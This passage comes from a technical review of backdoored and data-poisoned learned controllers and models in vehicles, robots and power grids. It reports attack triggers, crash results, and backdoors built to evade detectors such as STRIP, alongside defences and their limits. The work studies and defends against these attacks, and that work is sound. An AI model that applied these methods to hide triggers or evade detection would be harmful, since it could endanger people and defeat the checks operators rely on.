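Recovery becomes less likely the longer the trigger lasts. *A Scalable Design Approach to Resilient Architectures for Interconnected Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) simulates attackers who take over three connected subsystems at once and try to push their average temperature below a safe minimum. Two subsystems needed 0.0116 seconds to recover. The third needed 0.140 seconds and failed to recover, and the average fell below the minimum. When the recovery times met the paper's condition, the system stayed safe.

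Repeated triggers can make a control loop unsafe even when a single short trigger would not. That paper therefore also requires a minimum gap between attacks, so that the system can recover enough to withstand the next one. In the worked example, three steps of reversed feedback leave the machine with an error of 4.94. Ten steps of normal control then reduce the error only to 4.60. One more triggered step raises it to 6.52, and the normal controller can no longer bring the machine back.

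A person can help only if they have time to notice the problem, understand it and take over. Stein estimates that people can control movements up to about two cycles per second, which is why a long broomstick is easy to balance on the hand and a short one is impossible. Flying the X-29 by hand would be like balancing a one-foot stick, and he does not expect a pilot to manage that for long without automatic help. Even a person who reacts quickly must use the same limited actuators, so taking over at $x = 6$ would not help.

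### Why a slow, stable plant may ride it out

Suppose that errors in the plant shrink by 20% per step on their own:

$$x(k+1) = 0.8\,x(k) + u(k), \qquad -1 \le u(k) \le 1.$$

If a trigger zeroes the command, the error decays. If it forces a full outward push, the state approaches 5 but never passes it, because at 5 the plant's own tendency to return cancels the push. Once the trigger ends, the machine returns even if the controller does nothing. The actuator's limit now protects the machine, because it keeps a bad command from pushing the state to 10, where damage occurs.

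This protection fails if damage occurs sooner. With a wall at 3, a full push from $x = 1$ would cause a collision in 4 steps. The slower plant $x(k+1) = 0.99\,x(k) + 0.05\,u(k)$ has the same ceiling of 5 under a full push, but takes 69 steps to get from 1 to 3, during which someone might notice the drift or the trigger might end.

Abdi and colleagues calculated how long a control computer could run under an attacker's complete control before it had to restart with clean software. The longest safe interval was 1.23 seconds for a laboratory helicopter and 6,235 seconds, or about 1 hour and 44 minutes, for a simulated warehouse that had to stay between 20°C and 30°C. The warehouse temperature changes slowly even at full output because the heaters and coolers have limited power and the floor alone weighs 6,000 kg. These intervals allow for every command the actuators can carry out, so they would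 also cover the commands of a triggered backdoor. However, they are best cases, and the safe interval is shorter when the helicopter is already descending or when the weather outside the warehouse is very hot or cold.

A plant can also be stable in one condition and unstable in another. *What Breaks Embodied AI Security* argues that the same action can be safe or hazardous depending on the physical state, so checking an action once in advance is not enough. The Chernobyl reactor is an extreme example, though the accident involved no backdoor. In Stein's account, which he calls simplified, the reactor was stable at its normal thermal power of 3,200 megawatts but unstable at low power, where more steam strengthened the nuclear reaction, which produced still more steam. Operating rules therefore forbade sustained operation below 700 megawatts, but on the night of the accident in 1986 the operators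 were running the reactor at about 200. When the power began to rise, the automatic controller inserted all the control rods available to it as fast as they could move, but by then they were too weak and too slow to stop the rise.

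## Experiments on vehicles and robots

Several research groups have put backdoors into working controllers, triggered them and measured what the machine did. Most of these experiments used simulated cars and robots. A few used small real machines, and none used a real full-size vehicle. The most informative experiments also applied the trigger to a controller without a backdoor.

### Traffic jams on a ring road

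When 22 people drive round a single-lane ring 230 metres long, small variations in speed grow into waves of stopping and starting. One automated car that drives smoothly can remove the waves. In *Watch your back*, a paper closely related to their *Stop-and-Go*, Wang, Sarkar and colleagues (2020) used reinforcement learning to train a neural controller for such a car in simulation. The controller sets the car's acceleration based on its speed, the speed of the car ahead and the gap between them. About 20 seconds after the controller took over, at 100 seconds, the waves had gone and all the cars were moving at 5.3 metres per second (19 km/h).

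The researchers then added a backdoor, which barely changed the controller's performance in normal traffic. Over 400 seconds, the clean controller scored 601.28 and the backdoored one 601.18 on a measure that rewards steady traffic near the desired speed. In two other 400-second periods, the scores differed by less than 0.2%.

The backdoor is triggered when the automated car is travelling at about 5.1 metres per second, the car ahead has slowed to 2.2 and the gap is about 5 metres. This is unlikely to happen by itself in smoothly flowing traffic, so an attacker would have to drive the car in front. When the simulated car in front slowed in this way, the backdoored controller braked at 2.9 metres per second squared, whereas the clean controller would have braked at 0.84. The waves returned, and some cars came to a complete stop. Since braking is correct in this situation, anyone watching would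 probably have thought the car overcautious.

In a second version, the attacker wants the automated car to hit them from behind, because many countries hold the following driver responsible. The automated car was travelling at 5.73 metres per second, 3.44 metres behind a car travelling at 2.10. The clean controller braked at 1.64 metres per second squared. According to the paper's text, the backdoored controller braked at only 0.11, and the automated car hit the other car within a second. A figure caption instead gives the controller's output as 3.86, which is above the car's stated limit of 3. The cars would have collided with either value.

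The attack needs only one second of weak braking to cause a collision at about 13 km/h. Braking at 0.11 metres per second squared, the automated car gains 3.58 metres on the other car in that second, slightly more than the gap. Braking at 1.64 metres per second squared, it gains 2.81 metres and has 0.63 metres left. The automated car was still in its safe set when the trigger appeared, because full braking would have matched the other car's speed after a gain of only 2.2 metres.

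Wang and colleagues describe one triggered run of each version. Their simulation, which uses a single lane and low speeds, shows that a backdoor can make a traffic-smoothing controller cause jams or crashes. It does not show how reliably this would work among real drivers, who change lanes and react unpredictably.

### Crashes without a neural network

Burbano and colleagues tested their poisoned PID and LQR controllers in CARLA, a driving simulator, and produced crashes at motorway speeds.

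The cruise-control test involves three cars in a line. The attacker drives the first, the second has a clean cruise control, and the third has the poisoned one. The attacker speeds up and slows down in a regular rhythm, which the second car passes on to the third. The attacker wants the third car to hit the second while the first drives away undamaged. The researchers varied the speed between 72 and 104 km/h, the following distance between 15 and 20 metres, and the strength of the attacker's manoeuvre.

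When the attacker's acceleration peaked at 3 metres per second squared or less, the car with the poisoned PID controller crashed in 33% of simulations and the car with the poisoned LQR controller in 78%. With peaks between 3.5 and 5, both crashed every time. Cars with clean controllers never crashed in either range.

In one simulated crash, the attacker alternates between braking and accelerating, and the poisoned controller responds too late to each change. All three cars are travelling at 72 km/h when the attacker brakes, and the cars behind slow down too. After 5.5 seconds the attacker accelerates, but the poisoned car keeps braking for another 1.5 seconds. It then speeds up, reaching 100 km/h just after the attacker starts braking again at 11 seconds. It starts to slow at 12 seconds, too late to avoid hitting the car in front with a speed difference of 19 km/h.

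The manoeuvre requires large changes in the attacker's speed. In this example, the attacker's acceleration cycle repeats about every 11 seconds and peaks at 2.5 metres per second squared. If the acceleration follows a sine wave, as the researchers intended, the attacker's speed has to swing by about 33 km/h. A peak of 5 metres per second squared with the same cycle would require a swing of about 65 km/h. A person in the third car might well brake manually on seeing the traffic ahead do this. The simulation included no such person, and the cars had no separate system for detecting anomalies or avoiding a collision.

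The attack can still cause crashes when the attacker drives imperfectly. The researchers added random errors to manoeuvres whose acceleration peaked at 5 metres per second squared. Errors of up to 0.6 did not reduce the number of crashes, and with errors of up to 1.0, about 60% of the crashes still happened.

In the lane-keeping test, the attacker places evenly spaced patches on the road, which disturb the car's estimate of the lane centre at a regular rhythm as it drives. The car, which is 2.09 metres wide, crossed the lane marking by 1.30 metres (62% of its width) with the poisoned PID controller and by 0.90 metres (43%) with the poisoned LQR controller.

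The car with a clean controller did not cross the marking, but this was because the researchers had set the disturbance to the level at which that car just touched the marking. A slightly stronger disturbance would have pushed it across too. A fairer comparison is how far each car strayed from the centre of the lane. The clean car strayed 0.76 metres, while the poisoned cars strayed 2.05 and 1.65 metres, two to three times as far.

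The team also tested the cruise-control attack on two small robotic cars in a laboratory, one following the other at 1 metre per second. When the leading car varied its speed by 0.25 metres per second, the poisoned follower hit it in half of the trials. When the variation was 0.5 or 0.75 metres per second, the follower hit the leading car every time. A follower with a clean controller never hit it. The researchers ran only three trials of each attack, but the results show that the effect does not depend on a quirk of the simulator.

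The hazard in these experiments comes from learning control from data that someone else can alter, even slightly. In one test on the lane-keeping LQR controller, the researchers altered 10% of the data points, each by at most 0.1% of the largest value in the dataset. The resulting controller amplified a disturbance at its most sensitive frequency by a factor of 2.5, while the controller trained on unaltered data did not amplify it.

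A neural controller trained on recorded driving is vulnerable in the same way, and the weakness can be harder to detect. A poisoned PID or LQR controller responds in proportion to its inputs, so it also overreacts slightly to a faint version of the trigger rhythm. A neural network can behave normally until the trigger is almost complete and then change its command abruptly.

### Finding and preventing the poisoned tuning

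Burbano and colleagues used Acero, a program that searches for dangerous driving manoeuvres, to see whether a tester would find the weakness. Acero controlled the attacker's car and tried to make the other two cars collide. In 30 runs and more than 15 hours of testing per controller, it found one crash with the poisoned PID controller and none with the poisoned LQR controller.

Acero failed because at each moment it picks the action that most reduces the time left before a collision. The successful attack first lets that time increase and then cuts it rapidly, so Acero rejects the opening moves. A program that planned several seconds ahead might do better.

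An engineer could also look for the weakness directly by calculating how strongly the controlled car amplifies each frequency. The poisoned LQR cruise controller amplified one frequency by a factor of about five, which should stand out on a graph if the engineer has a good model of the car. Acero's failure is therefore evidence against one kind of search, but little evidence about testing in general.

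The researchers tried two ways to prevent the weakness during tuning. The first was regularisation, a standard technique that penalises large values to make the result depend less on small details of the data. The table shows the largest amplification at any frequency, converted from decibels.

| Poisoned controller | Without regularisation | With regularisation |
|---|---|---|
| PID cruise control | 1.5 | 1.1 |
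| LQR cruise control | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| PID lane keeping | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| LQR lane keeping | 1.9 | 1.0 |

Regularisation helped three of the controllers but not the LQR cruise control, which had the worst weakness. In the PID method, the penalty applies to the controller's parameters and pulls them towards zero. In the LQR method, it applies to intermediate quantities, and a later step can still produce a controller that reacts sharply to one frequency. A heavier penalty would not fully solve the problem for PID either, because a controller whose parameters are all zero does nothing.

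The second defence is to tune the controller on the assumption that someone may have altered the data. Let $K$ be the LQR controller, $L(K)$ its cost in normal driving and $\Sigma_\varepsilon$ the set of all models of the car that fit the data if every recorded value could be wrong by up to $\varepsilon$. The tuning program then solves

$$\min_K\; L(K) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|G_{K,M}\|_\infty < \Gamma \;\text{ for every model } M \in \Sigma_\varepsilon,$$

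where $\|G_{K,M}\|_\infty$ is the largest amplification when controller $K$ drives a car that behaves like $M$, and $\Gamma$ is the most that the engineer will accept. There are infinitely many such models, so a computer cannot check them one at a time. The researchers used a theorem called the matrix S-lemma to replace all the conditions with a single one that standard software can handle.

The resulting mathematical guarantee holds only for alterations no larger than $\varepsilon$, which the engineer has to choose without knowing what the attacker did. A larger $\varepsilon$ covers more attacks, but the controller must then work for more possible cars, which will usually make it more cautious.

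For the LQR cruise control, a graph shows that the protected controller responds almost exactly like a clean one, even after poisoning. The researchers also say that the attacker could not cause a crash in several simulations, but they give no crash rates. The method depends on the simple mathematical form of an LQR controller and does not carry over directly to a neural network.

### A robot at its charging station

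Younesi and colleagues tested their backdoor on a simulated robot that checks stock in a shop. The trigger zone was a 20-centimetre square around the charging station. In the first test, the robot completed its rounds, entered the zone and stopped about 9 centimetres from the charger. Inside the zone, the added network's output was on average 90% of the way from its normal value to the value that stops the wheels. Elsewhere it was off by about 1%.

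The researchers describe the second test, the tenfold increase in wheel speed, as sudden hazardous motion, but the robot would still be moving slowly. The original controller slows the robot down as it nears its destination. No point in the zone is more than about 14 centimetres from the charger, so the robot would normally be moving forward at no more than 2.8 centimetres per second. The tenfold increase would raise that to at most 28 centimetres per second, or about 1 km/h. The same increase would be much more dangerous in the middle of a long aisle, where the robot is already moving fast.

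This second backdoor is also less well hidden. The researchers report an average deviation of 3.4% outside the zone, measured against the full range of the multiplier. If that range runs from 1 to 10, the multiplier was off by about 0.3 on average, enough to change the wheel speeds by roughly 30%. Their graph shows the multiplier close to 1 for most of the journey, so most of the error probably occurs just outside the zone. A tester who closely watched the robot approach its charger might notice the error.

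The simulated robot also reaches any commanded speed instantly. It has no mass, its wheels never slip, and its motors have no maximum speed. A real motor might not be able to reach ten times its normal speed, or might not reach it before the robot leaves the 20-centimetre zone. Stopping needs no extra power, so the first test is more likely to carry over to a real robot.

### Controllers trained to obey safety limits

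Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards a controller for completing its task and may teach it to take dangerous short cuts. Safe reinforcement learning adds a second signal, a cost, which rises when the machine does something unsafe. If $r_t$ is the reward and $c_t$ the cost at step $t$, training looks for the policy $\pi$ that solves, in outline,

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t c_t\Big] \le \kappa,$$

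where $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over many runs and $\kappa$ is the highest acceptable average cost. The limit applies to the average, so a policy can satisfy it and still be unsafe in some runs.

Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) showed in *PNAct* that an attacker who carries out this training can produce a policy that obeys the limit only when the trigger is absent. In their simulations, a simple point-like robot, a car and a four-legged walker called an ant each had to reach a goal while avoiding eight hazardous areas. Five vases stood in the way, and a particular arrangement of them was the trigger, so an attacker would only have to move some objects to activate it, without touching the machine or its sensors.

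In one test with the car, when the vases were in random positions, the backdoored policy had an average reward of 16.9 and an average cost of 16.7, well below the cost limit of 25. With the vases in the trigger arrangement, the reward rose to 26.6 and the cost to 46.8. The car performed its task better because it had stopped avoiding the hazards, so an operator who monitored only task performance would have seen an improvement.

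The backdoored policies could look safer than clean ones. The researchers trained nine clean policies with three safe-learning methods, and four of the nine policies exceeded the cost limit in normal conditions. The backdoored policies stayed within the limit in 44 of 45 settings. A buyer who compared average costs could therefore have rejected a clean policy and accepted a backdoored one. Moving the vases into the trigger arrangement had little effect on the costs of the clean safe policies, which shows that the arrangement itself did not make the task more dangerous.

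By the paper's criteria, the attack was effective and well hidden in 40 of the 45 settings. However, the criteria count the attack as effective if it raises the average cost by any amount and the result is above 25. In one of the successful settings, the cost rose only from 24.99 to 25.78. Each average comes from 100 runs that varied by about 30, so a difference this small could easily be chance. The attack tended to be weaker when triggered examples made up a smaller share of the training, and four of the five failures occurred at the lowest share in the table.

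The variation between runs also makes a single triggered run hard to recognise. In the car test, the cost of runs without the trigger varied by about 22 around an average of 16.7, so some of those runs must have gone well over the limit. An investigator who saw one run with a cost of 47 might reasonably attribute it to chance.

Jiang, Liu and Kong, in *Backdoor Attacks on Safe Reinforcement Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, attacked a stricter kind of training, in which engineers write the safety rules in a formal language called signal temporal logic. A typical rule says that the machine must reach its goal at some point before time $T$ and must stay out of certain areas throughout. The language also gives a number for how well the machine kept to a rule. For a rule to stay at least $d_{\min}$ from a wall, for example, the number is

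$$\rho = \min_{0 \le t \le T} \big(d(t) - d_{\min}\big),$$

where $d(t)$ is the distance at time $t$. A negative value means that the machine broke the rule at least once. Training uses this number as the reward.

A formal safety rule does not protect a controller if an attacker can interfere with its training. Jiang and colleagues study an attacker who can change the sensor data and the reward during training and, in a stronger version of the attack, the actions as well. They report that in four simulated tasks the resulting policies broke the safety rules when triggered and otherwise behaved normally. The formal rule guides the training, but nobody has proved that the finished network obeys it.

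They also distinguish active backdoors, which the attacker triggers by altering the sensor readings, from passive ones, which are triggered by a normal state of the machine. A robot arm with a passive backdoor might work normally until it came close to a wall, then hit it. They consider the passive kind more harmful because the machine is already near danger and has less time to react when the backdoor activates.

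### A printed patch in front of a real robot

Real robots often combine a camera with other sensors, and an attacker may be able to influence only one of them. In *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability*, Huang, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested this case on a TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot common in research. The robot's neural controller used camera images and laser-measured distances from a lidar. The researchers trained the controller in simulation and then had the real robot drive to a goal while avoiding obstacles. The trigger was a printed patch on the floor.

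Without the patch, the backdoored robot reached its goal in 89.1% of trials, compared with 91.1% for a robot with a clean controller. With the patch in view, it carried out the attacker's chosen behaviour (turning left, turning right, driving straight ahead or stopping) in 83.5% of trials. In one demonstration, the robot drove straight ahead and hit an obstacle.

Three older attacks did much worse on the same robot, with success rates of 21.3%, 34.5% and 57.0%. According to the paper, such attacks can be highly successful in simulation, where the attacker usually controls everything the network receives. On the real robot, the lidar readings changed from one run to the next while the patch stayed the same. Training the paper's own backdoor with a single fixed patch instead of a varied set reduced its success rate from 83.5% to 43.4%. A high success rate in simulation may therefore be a poor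 predictor of success on a real machine, although an attacker who prepares for the difference can avoid much of the drop.

The lidar worked correctly throughout. As the robot drove towards an obstacle, its controller received accurate distances, but the backdoor made the network issue the attacker's command anyway. A second sensor gives little protection if its readings go only to the network that contains the backdoor.

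The attack also became easier to notice as it became stronger. When the researchers poisoned 15% of the training steps instead of 5%, the attack's success rate rose to 89.4%, but the robot reached its goal in only 81.6% of normal trials. They do not report the number of trials, so small differences between these percentages may mean little. The attack's success rate counts any of the four behaviours, including stopping, which is much less dangerous than driving into something. The robot's top speed was 0.22 metres per second, or 0.8 km/h.

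### Poisoned world models

An attacker may not need to modify the controller. In *When the World Lies*, the attacker supplies only the world model, and the victim builds a controller on top of it, using clean data and a task of their own choosing. When the trigger is in view, the backdoor makes the attacker's chosen action look best, so the victim's controller selects it.

The paper tests two ways of using a world model. In four tasks, the victim trained a controller using the model's predictions, and the paper reports a score. In the other four, a planner used the model to compare sequences of actions before each move, and the paper reports a success rate. The last column of the table shows how closely the triggered commands matched the attacker's target. A value of 1 means they pointed in exactly the same direction, and 0 means they were unrelated.

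| Task | Clean model | Poisoned, no trigger | Poisoned, with trigger | Match with target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walker, walking | 958 | 961 | 42 | 1.00 |
| Cheetah-like runner | 874 | 861 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Four-legged walker | 697 | 519 | 209 | 0.95 |
| Two-legged walker, running | 491 | 445 | 40 | 0.33 |
| Reaching with an arm | 81% | 78% | 11% | 0.95 |
| Moving between two rooms | 88% | 87% | 29% | 0.89 |
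| Pushing an object | 90% | 82% | 1% | 0.88 |
| Handling a cube | 72% | 67% | 25% | 0.69 |

The attack was strongest in the first two rows. The controllers performed normally without the trigger but failed almost completely with it, and the attacker controlled every joint.

The attack was weaker on the four-legged walker. With the poisoned model, the walker scored about a quarter below normal, which a careful buyer might notice, and the trigger gave the attacker control of only 8 of its 12 joints. In the cube task, the attacker controlled four of the five parts of the command.

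In the running task, the victim trained a controller for running on a world model that the attacker had prepared for walking. Four of the six joints moved as the attacker intended and two moved the opposite way, so the match was about $(4-2)/6 = 0.33$. The walker still failed at its task, so the attack could disrupt the machine even though it didn't produce the exact movement the attacker intended.

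In a separate test, the trigger was visible to the reaching arm for 100 steps and then disappeared. The arm's commands followed the attacker's target during those steps and returned to normal afterwards, and the arm still completed its task every time. The attack only delayed the simulated arm, but a real arm could strike a person before returning to normal.

The poisoned models were not always easy to recognise from their accuracy on ordinary images. When the researchers compared four of them with seven clean models, three were within the normal range and one was clearly abnormal.

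The backdoored models were also hard to repair. After moderate retraining on clean data, the two-legged walker scored 952 without the trigger and 17 with it. Much stronger retraining removed the difference, giving 648 and 670, but the same treatment reduced a clean model's score to 156. For the reaching arm, retraining cut the match with the attacker's target from 0.95 to 0.40, but the arm still succeeded in only 8% of triggered attempts. A clean model also does worse in this task when the patch is visible, so the backdoor caused only part of the loss.

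The researchers also tried to detect the trigger while the controller was running, using a method called STRIP. It mixes each camera image with several ordinary ones and checks whether the controller keeps choosing the same action. If it does, the image probably contains a trigger. STRIP separated triggered from normal images perfectly when the trigger was a visible patch, but much less well when it was faint noise spread across the whole image. A version that examined the network's internal representation of the image worked on both kinds of trigger, but did no better than guessing after the researchers redesigned the backdoor to evade it.

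Even with a perfect detector, a moving robot would need a safe action to fall back on, because its controller has to send some command at every step. An image classifier, by contrast, can return no label for a suspicious picture.

All these tests took place in simulation, and the triggers were changes to the simulated scene or to the camera images. Nobody printed a trigger and showed it to a real camera. The results of Huang and colleagues suggest that doing so could reduce the success rate considerably.

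Other backdoors cause errors in perception or planning that a sound low-level controller cannot correct. Younesi and colleagues cite a study of a drone landing system whose poisoned vision model performed much worse when the trigger was in view. They also cite TrojanRobot, an attack on robots that use a model combining vision and language. *When the World Lies* describes INFUSE, which put backdoors into large models that turn images and instructions into robot actions. In that work, the backdoors could survive extensive retraining.

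### From small robots to full-size machines

The experiments define success differently, so their percentages are not comparable. The table also shows how slowly the real machines moved.

| Experiment | Setting | Highest speed | What counted as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Simulated cars | About 6 m/s | A traffic jam or a collision |
| Burbano and colleagues, cruise control | Simulated cars | Over 29 m/s | A collision |
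| Burbano and colleagues, small cars | Real, in a laboratory | About 1 m/s | A collision |
| Younesi and colleagues | Simulated shop robot | About 0.3 m/s at the trigger | A change in wheel speed |
| Huang and colleagues | Real, indoors | 0.22 m/s | The attacker's chosen movement |

Kinetic energy increases with the square of speed, so a car at 72 km/h carries about 8,000 times as much energy per kilogram as the TurtleBot3 at its top speed. A command that makes the robot bump into a box could kill someone if a car obeyed it. But a car's brakes, tyres and mass limit how quickly it can follow a bad command, and it may have a driver who could intervene. The tests on real machines show that a triggered command can still take effect with noisy sensors and real motors, but not how often a full-size vehicle would crash.

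None of these experiments included an independent safeguard. A simple device that stopped the TurtleBot3 whenever the lidar detected something close ahead would probably have prevented its collision. The experiments therefore show what a backdoored controller does when nothing overrides it. That is the worst case for most modern vehicles, but it may be realistic for a cheap robot.

The researchers also chose the triggers, built the backdoors and made sure the triggers appeared. A crash rate of 100% means the car crashed whenever the attacker carried out the full manoeuvre. It does not show how often an attacker could get into position, or whether an independent tester would have found the backdoor first. Acero comes closest to an independent test, but it is a single program, and the researchers who planted the weakness also ran the program.

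In these experiments, nobody measured how often a trigger would occur by accident in ordinary use. Even a rare trigger could matter, because a manufacturer may install the same controller in a whole fleet. If normal traffic produced the trigger once in every million kilometres, a test programme of 100,000 kilometres would probably miss it, but 10,000 cars that each drive 50 kilometres a day would encounter it about once every two days, with no attacker present. These accidental triggers could injure people the attacker never meant to harm and give the manufacturer its first evidence that something was wrong.

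## Power grids, water systems and process plants

A backdoor can affect a power station or waterworks the way it affects a simulated car only if a learned model there controls equipment directly. Few documented plants give a model that control. Most backdoor research on infrastructure therefore studies models that advise people or other software, and the best evidence of physical danger comes from grid experiments that did not involve backdoors.

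### Where learned models sit in a plant

Engineers often describe an industrial site with the Purdue model, which sorts its equipment into levels, from the sensors and valves that touch the process up to the office network. The US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight partner agencies used these levels to list where AI appears in operational technology (OT), the hardware and software that run physical processes. The table condenses their list from *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025).

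| Level | Equipment | Examples of AI use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors and actuators | Supplying data for training models |
| 1 | Local controllers | Detecting anomalies, balancing loads, keeping a known safe state |
| 2 | Control systems and operators' screens for one process | Spotting early signs of equipment trouble |
| 3 | Supervision of the whole site | Predicting maintenance needs, recommending actions to operators |
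| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Improving workflows, looking for security threats |

Only level 1 includes anything close to control, and the models there are small and pre-trained. At levels 2 and 3, a backdoor would usually have to influence a person's decisions, for example by hiding a warning or recommending a bad setting. Language models are mostly used at levels 4 and 5. CISA expects vendors to sell more devices with built-in AI that can modify control, though it advises operators to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop.

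### Learned controllers in service

The clearest case of direct authority is at a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, where ENEOS Materials purifies butadiene for synthetic rubber. Operators at one distillation tower used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible. In January 2022, a controller trained by reinforcement learning ran the valves for 35 days without anyone stepping in. Yokogawa (2023), which supplies the software, announced that ENEOS would formally adopt it after almost a year of testing, and reported that it used 40% less steam than manual control. The controller has run for more than four years, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, an account of a 2026 conference talk that Yokogawa helped pay for.

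ENEOS introduced the controller slowly. Engineers trained it on a simulator, and for six months operators read its recommendations and typed in the ones they accepted. That review should expose ordinary mistakes, but a backdoor with a rare trigger would probably go undetected. The controller still works within rule-based limits, the plant's older alarms and interlocks remain active, and operators can switch it off. It was trained with Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming, which is a kernel method, so strictly the tower's learned controller is not a neural network.

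Google uses neural networks to control cooling in its data centres. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a system that collects readings from thousands of sensors every five minutes. Its networks predict how different combinations of actions would affect energy use, and the system picks the combination that would use the least energy within a set of safety constraints. A local control system checks the chosen actions against its own constraints and then carries them out. An earlier version, which only recommended actions, saved around 40% of cooling energy, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018). The autonomous version saved less, about 30% in its first months, partly because the engineers had narrowed the range in which it could act.

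The networks in Google's system make predictions, and a search through those predictions produces the command. *When the World Lies* attacked a similar arrangement with poisoned world models that made the attacker's chosen action look best. A backdoored predictor could mislead Google's system in the same way, but only within the limits the local system enforces.

In commercial buildings, a learned agent was given less authority. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes live experiments at two sites in which the agent recommended target values for the cooling equipment and conventional controllers followed them. The old rules took over whenever the agent had no safe action available. The survey does not count Google's system as confirmed reinforcement learning, because no public primary source shows that it is more than predictive control. Even in data centres, *Dual-Loop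 Control in DCVerse* (2026) describes reinforcement learning at production scale as still in its early stages.

AI mostly has an advisory role on power grids. Operators use it to monitor transmission lines and isolate faults, according to RAND's *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid*. California's grid operator has piloted generative AI for managing outages (Smart Energy International, *California ISO pilots OATI’s generative AI platform purpose-built for the energy industry*, 2025). The method described in *Utilization of artificial intelligence for voltage and reactive power control* (2026) may come closest to direct control. It learns from historical grid data and then helps to set generator voltages on-line. How much control it has depends on whether an operator must confirm each setting.

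Faster grid control is still at the research stage. Sandia National Laboratories' *As data-center demand grows, Sandia advances AI controls to keep voltage steady* describes ongoing laboratory tests of AI that steadies voltage through inverters and batteries. *Generative Autonomous Grid Control* (Shamseldein, 2026) proposes a learned model that would adjust generation to keep the grid's frequency steady, with a two-stage safety system between the model and the generators.

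The learned controllers with the most authority therefore run slow processes. When a system acts every 5 or 15 minutes, an operator usually has time to notice a bad command, as in the simulated warehouse that could withstand almost two hours of hostile control. Parts of a power grid can become unstable in about a second, but learned control has hardly been used there outside the laboratory.

### Backdoored forecasts

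A distribution network carries electricity from the main grid to homes and businesses. Many now include solar panels, batteries and car chargers, so their operators need forecasts of supply. An optimisation program uses the forecast to calculate when to charge batteries, buy power or adjust voltage equipment.

Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Intention*, put a backdoor called GridTroj into the forecasting model. They simulated four standard networks of 13 to 123 buses, the points where lines and equipment connect. The optimiser made decisions from each 24-hour forecast, and the researchers then applied those decisions to what actually happened.

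The experiments covered three tasks. Voltage control reduces power losses and keeps voltages within limits. Economic dispatch schedules storage and purchases at the lowest cost. The combined task does both and also schedules car charging. The table averages the results over the four networks. "Excess" is how far the final result exceeded the best possible with a perfect forecast, measured as losses plus penalties for bad voltages in voltage control and as operating cost in the other two tasks. A violation is a voltage more than 5% above or below nominal.

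| Task | Excess, clean model | Excess, triggered | Violations, clean model | Violations, triggered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voltage control | 11% | 87% | 0.12% | 0.80% |
| Economic dispatch | 1.3% | 18.5% | 0.07% | 0.28% |
| Combined | 3.1% | 27.8% | 0.14% | 0.48% |

In economic dispatch, the triggered forecast raised operating costs about 17% above those with the clean forecast. Voltage violations became three to six times as common, but their rate still averaged less than 1%. That rate does not measure how far outside the limits the voltages went.

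In a case study on the 33-bus network, the triggered model forecast too much solar power, so the batteries did not charge enough in advance. The network then had to buy electricity at peak prices in the evening and interrupt car charging. The attack disrupted the charging schedules but did not change the settings of the voltage transformer or the capacitors.

Chen and colleagues also consider a network that cannot reduce car charging in real time. In that case, their optimiser found no solution that met all the limits, which they interpret as a severe security failure. The result shows that the schedule would break a limit somewhere, but they did not simulate a blackout or damaged equipment. A real operator might also revise the schedule during the day once solar output fell short, which would limit the harm if the later forecasts were sound.

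The backdoor was hard to notice from accuracy without the trigger. On the 33-bus network, the backdoored model's mean squared error was 0.050, compared with 0.046 for the clean model. Two programs that look for anomalies in the data did little better than guessing. The size of a forecast error is a poor guide to the damage it causes. Two older backdoors, designed only to push the forecast towards a chosen pattern, did less damage than GridTroj, with excesses of 46% and 60% in voltage control compared with 87%.

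### Backdoored fault diagnosis

A learned model can help identify which power line has failed. Bai, Wang and Li (2022), in *Physics-Constrained Backdoor Attacks on Power System Fault Localization*, ran an early test of a backdoor in such a model, using a simulated 68-bus grid. The model had to choose among 86 fault locations and normal operation. With 10% of the training data poisoned, the trigger made three types of model output the attacker's chosen location more than 98.4% of the time on average. Accuracy on untriggered data fell by only 0.04 and 1.81 percentage points for the two neural networks. For the third model, which was not a neural network, it fell by 9.31 points, enough for a careful buyer to notice.

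*Backdoor Attacks on Fault Detection and Localization in Cyber-Physical Systems* reports a more worrying error on a simulated 123-bus network. When the backdoor was triggered, the model classified voltage faults as normal operation, so an operator relying on it would not know anything was wrong. The model's accuracy on clean data was 0.84, compared with 0.87 for a model without the backdoor. The attack became more effective as the share of poisoned data rose.

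Neither Bai and colleagues nor Kim, Kim and Euom, in their alarm-model experiment, simulated what would happen after a wrong diagnosis. Bai and colleagues warn of cascading failures and blackouts, but their study leaves out how the grid, its protective relays and its operators would respond.

In all these experiments, the backdoor corrupts a forecast, a diagnosis or an alarm, not the controller itself, and other software or a person must then act on the error. Researchers have also put backdoors into controllers, but mostly in standard test problems and in the cars and robots already described. In *UNIDOOR* (2025), for instance, a controller with a triggered backdoor failed to balance a pole on a cart in every trial.

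The nearest comparison comes from *A Novel Bifurcation Method for Observation Perturbation Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024), which tested attacks on a learned controller that managed electricity demand and had no backdoor. The strongest attack more than tripled power consumption by altering the readings the controller received. The changes to the readings were obvious, but a backdoor might not need such obvious changes. The result shows that a bad decision by a learned controller can greatly increase the load on a grid, but not that anyone could hide such a decision in the model in advance.

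### How a permitted command can destabilise a grid

Solar panels and batteries connect to the grid through inverters, which convert direct current to alternating current under fast digital control. An inverter receives a dispatch command with two numbers, active power $P$ and reactive power $Q$. Active power does useful work, while reactive power flows back and forth and helps maintain the voltage. Each inverter has a permitted range for both.

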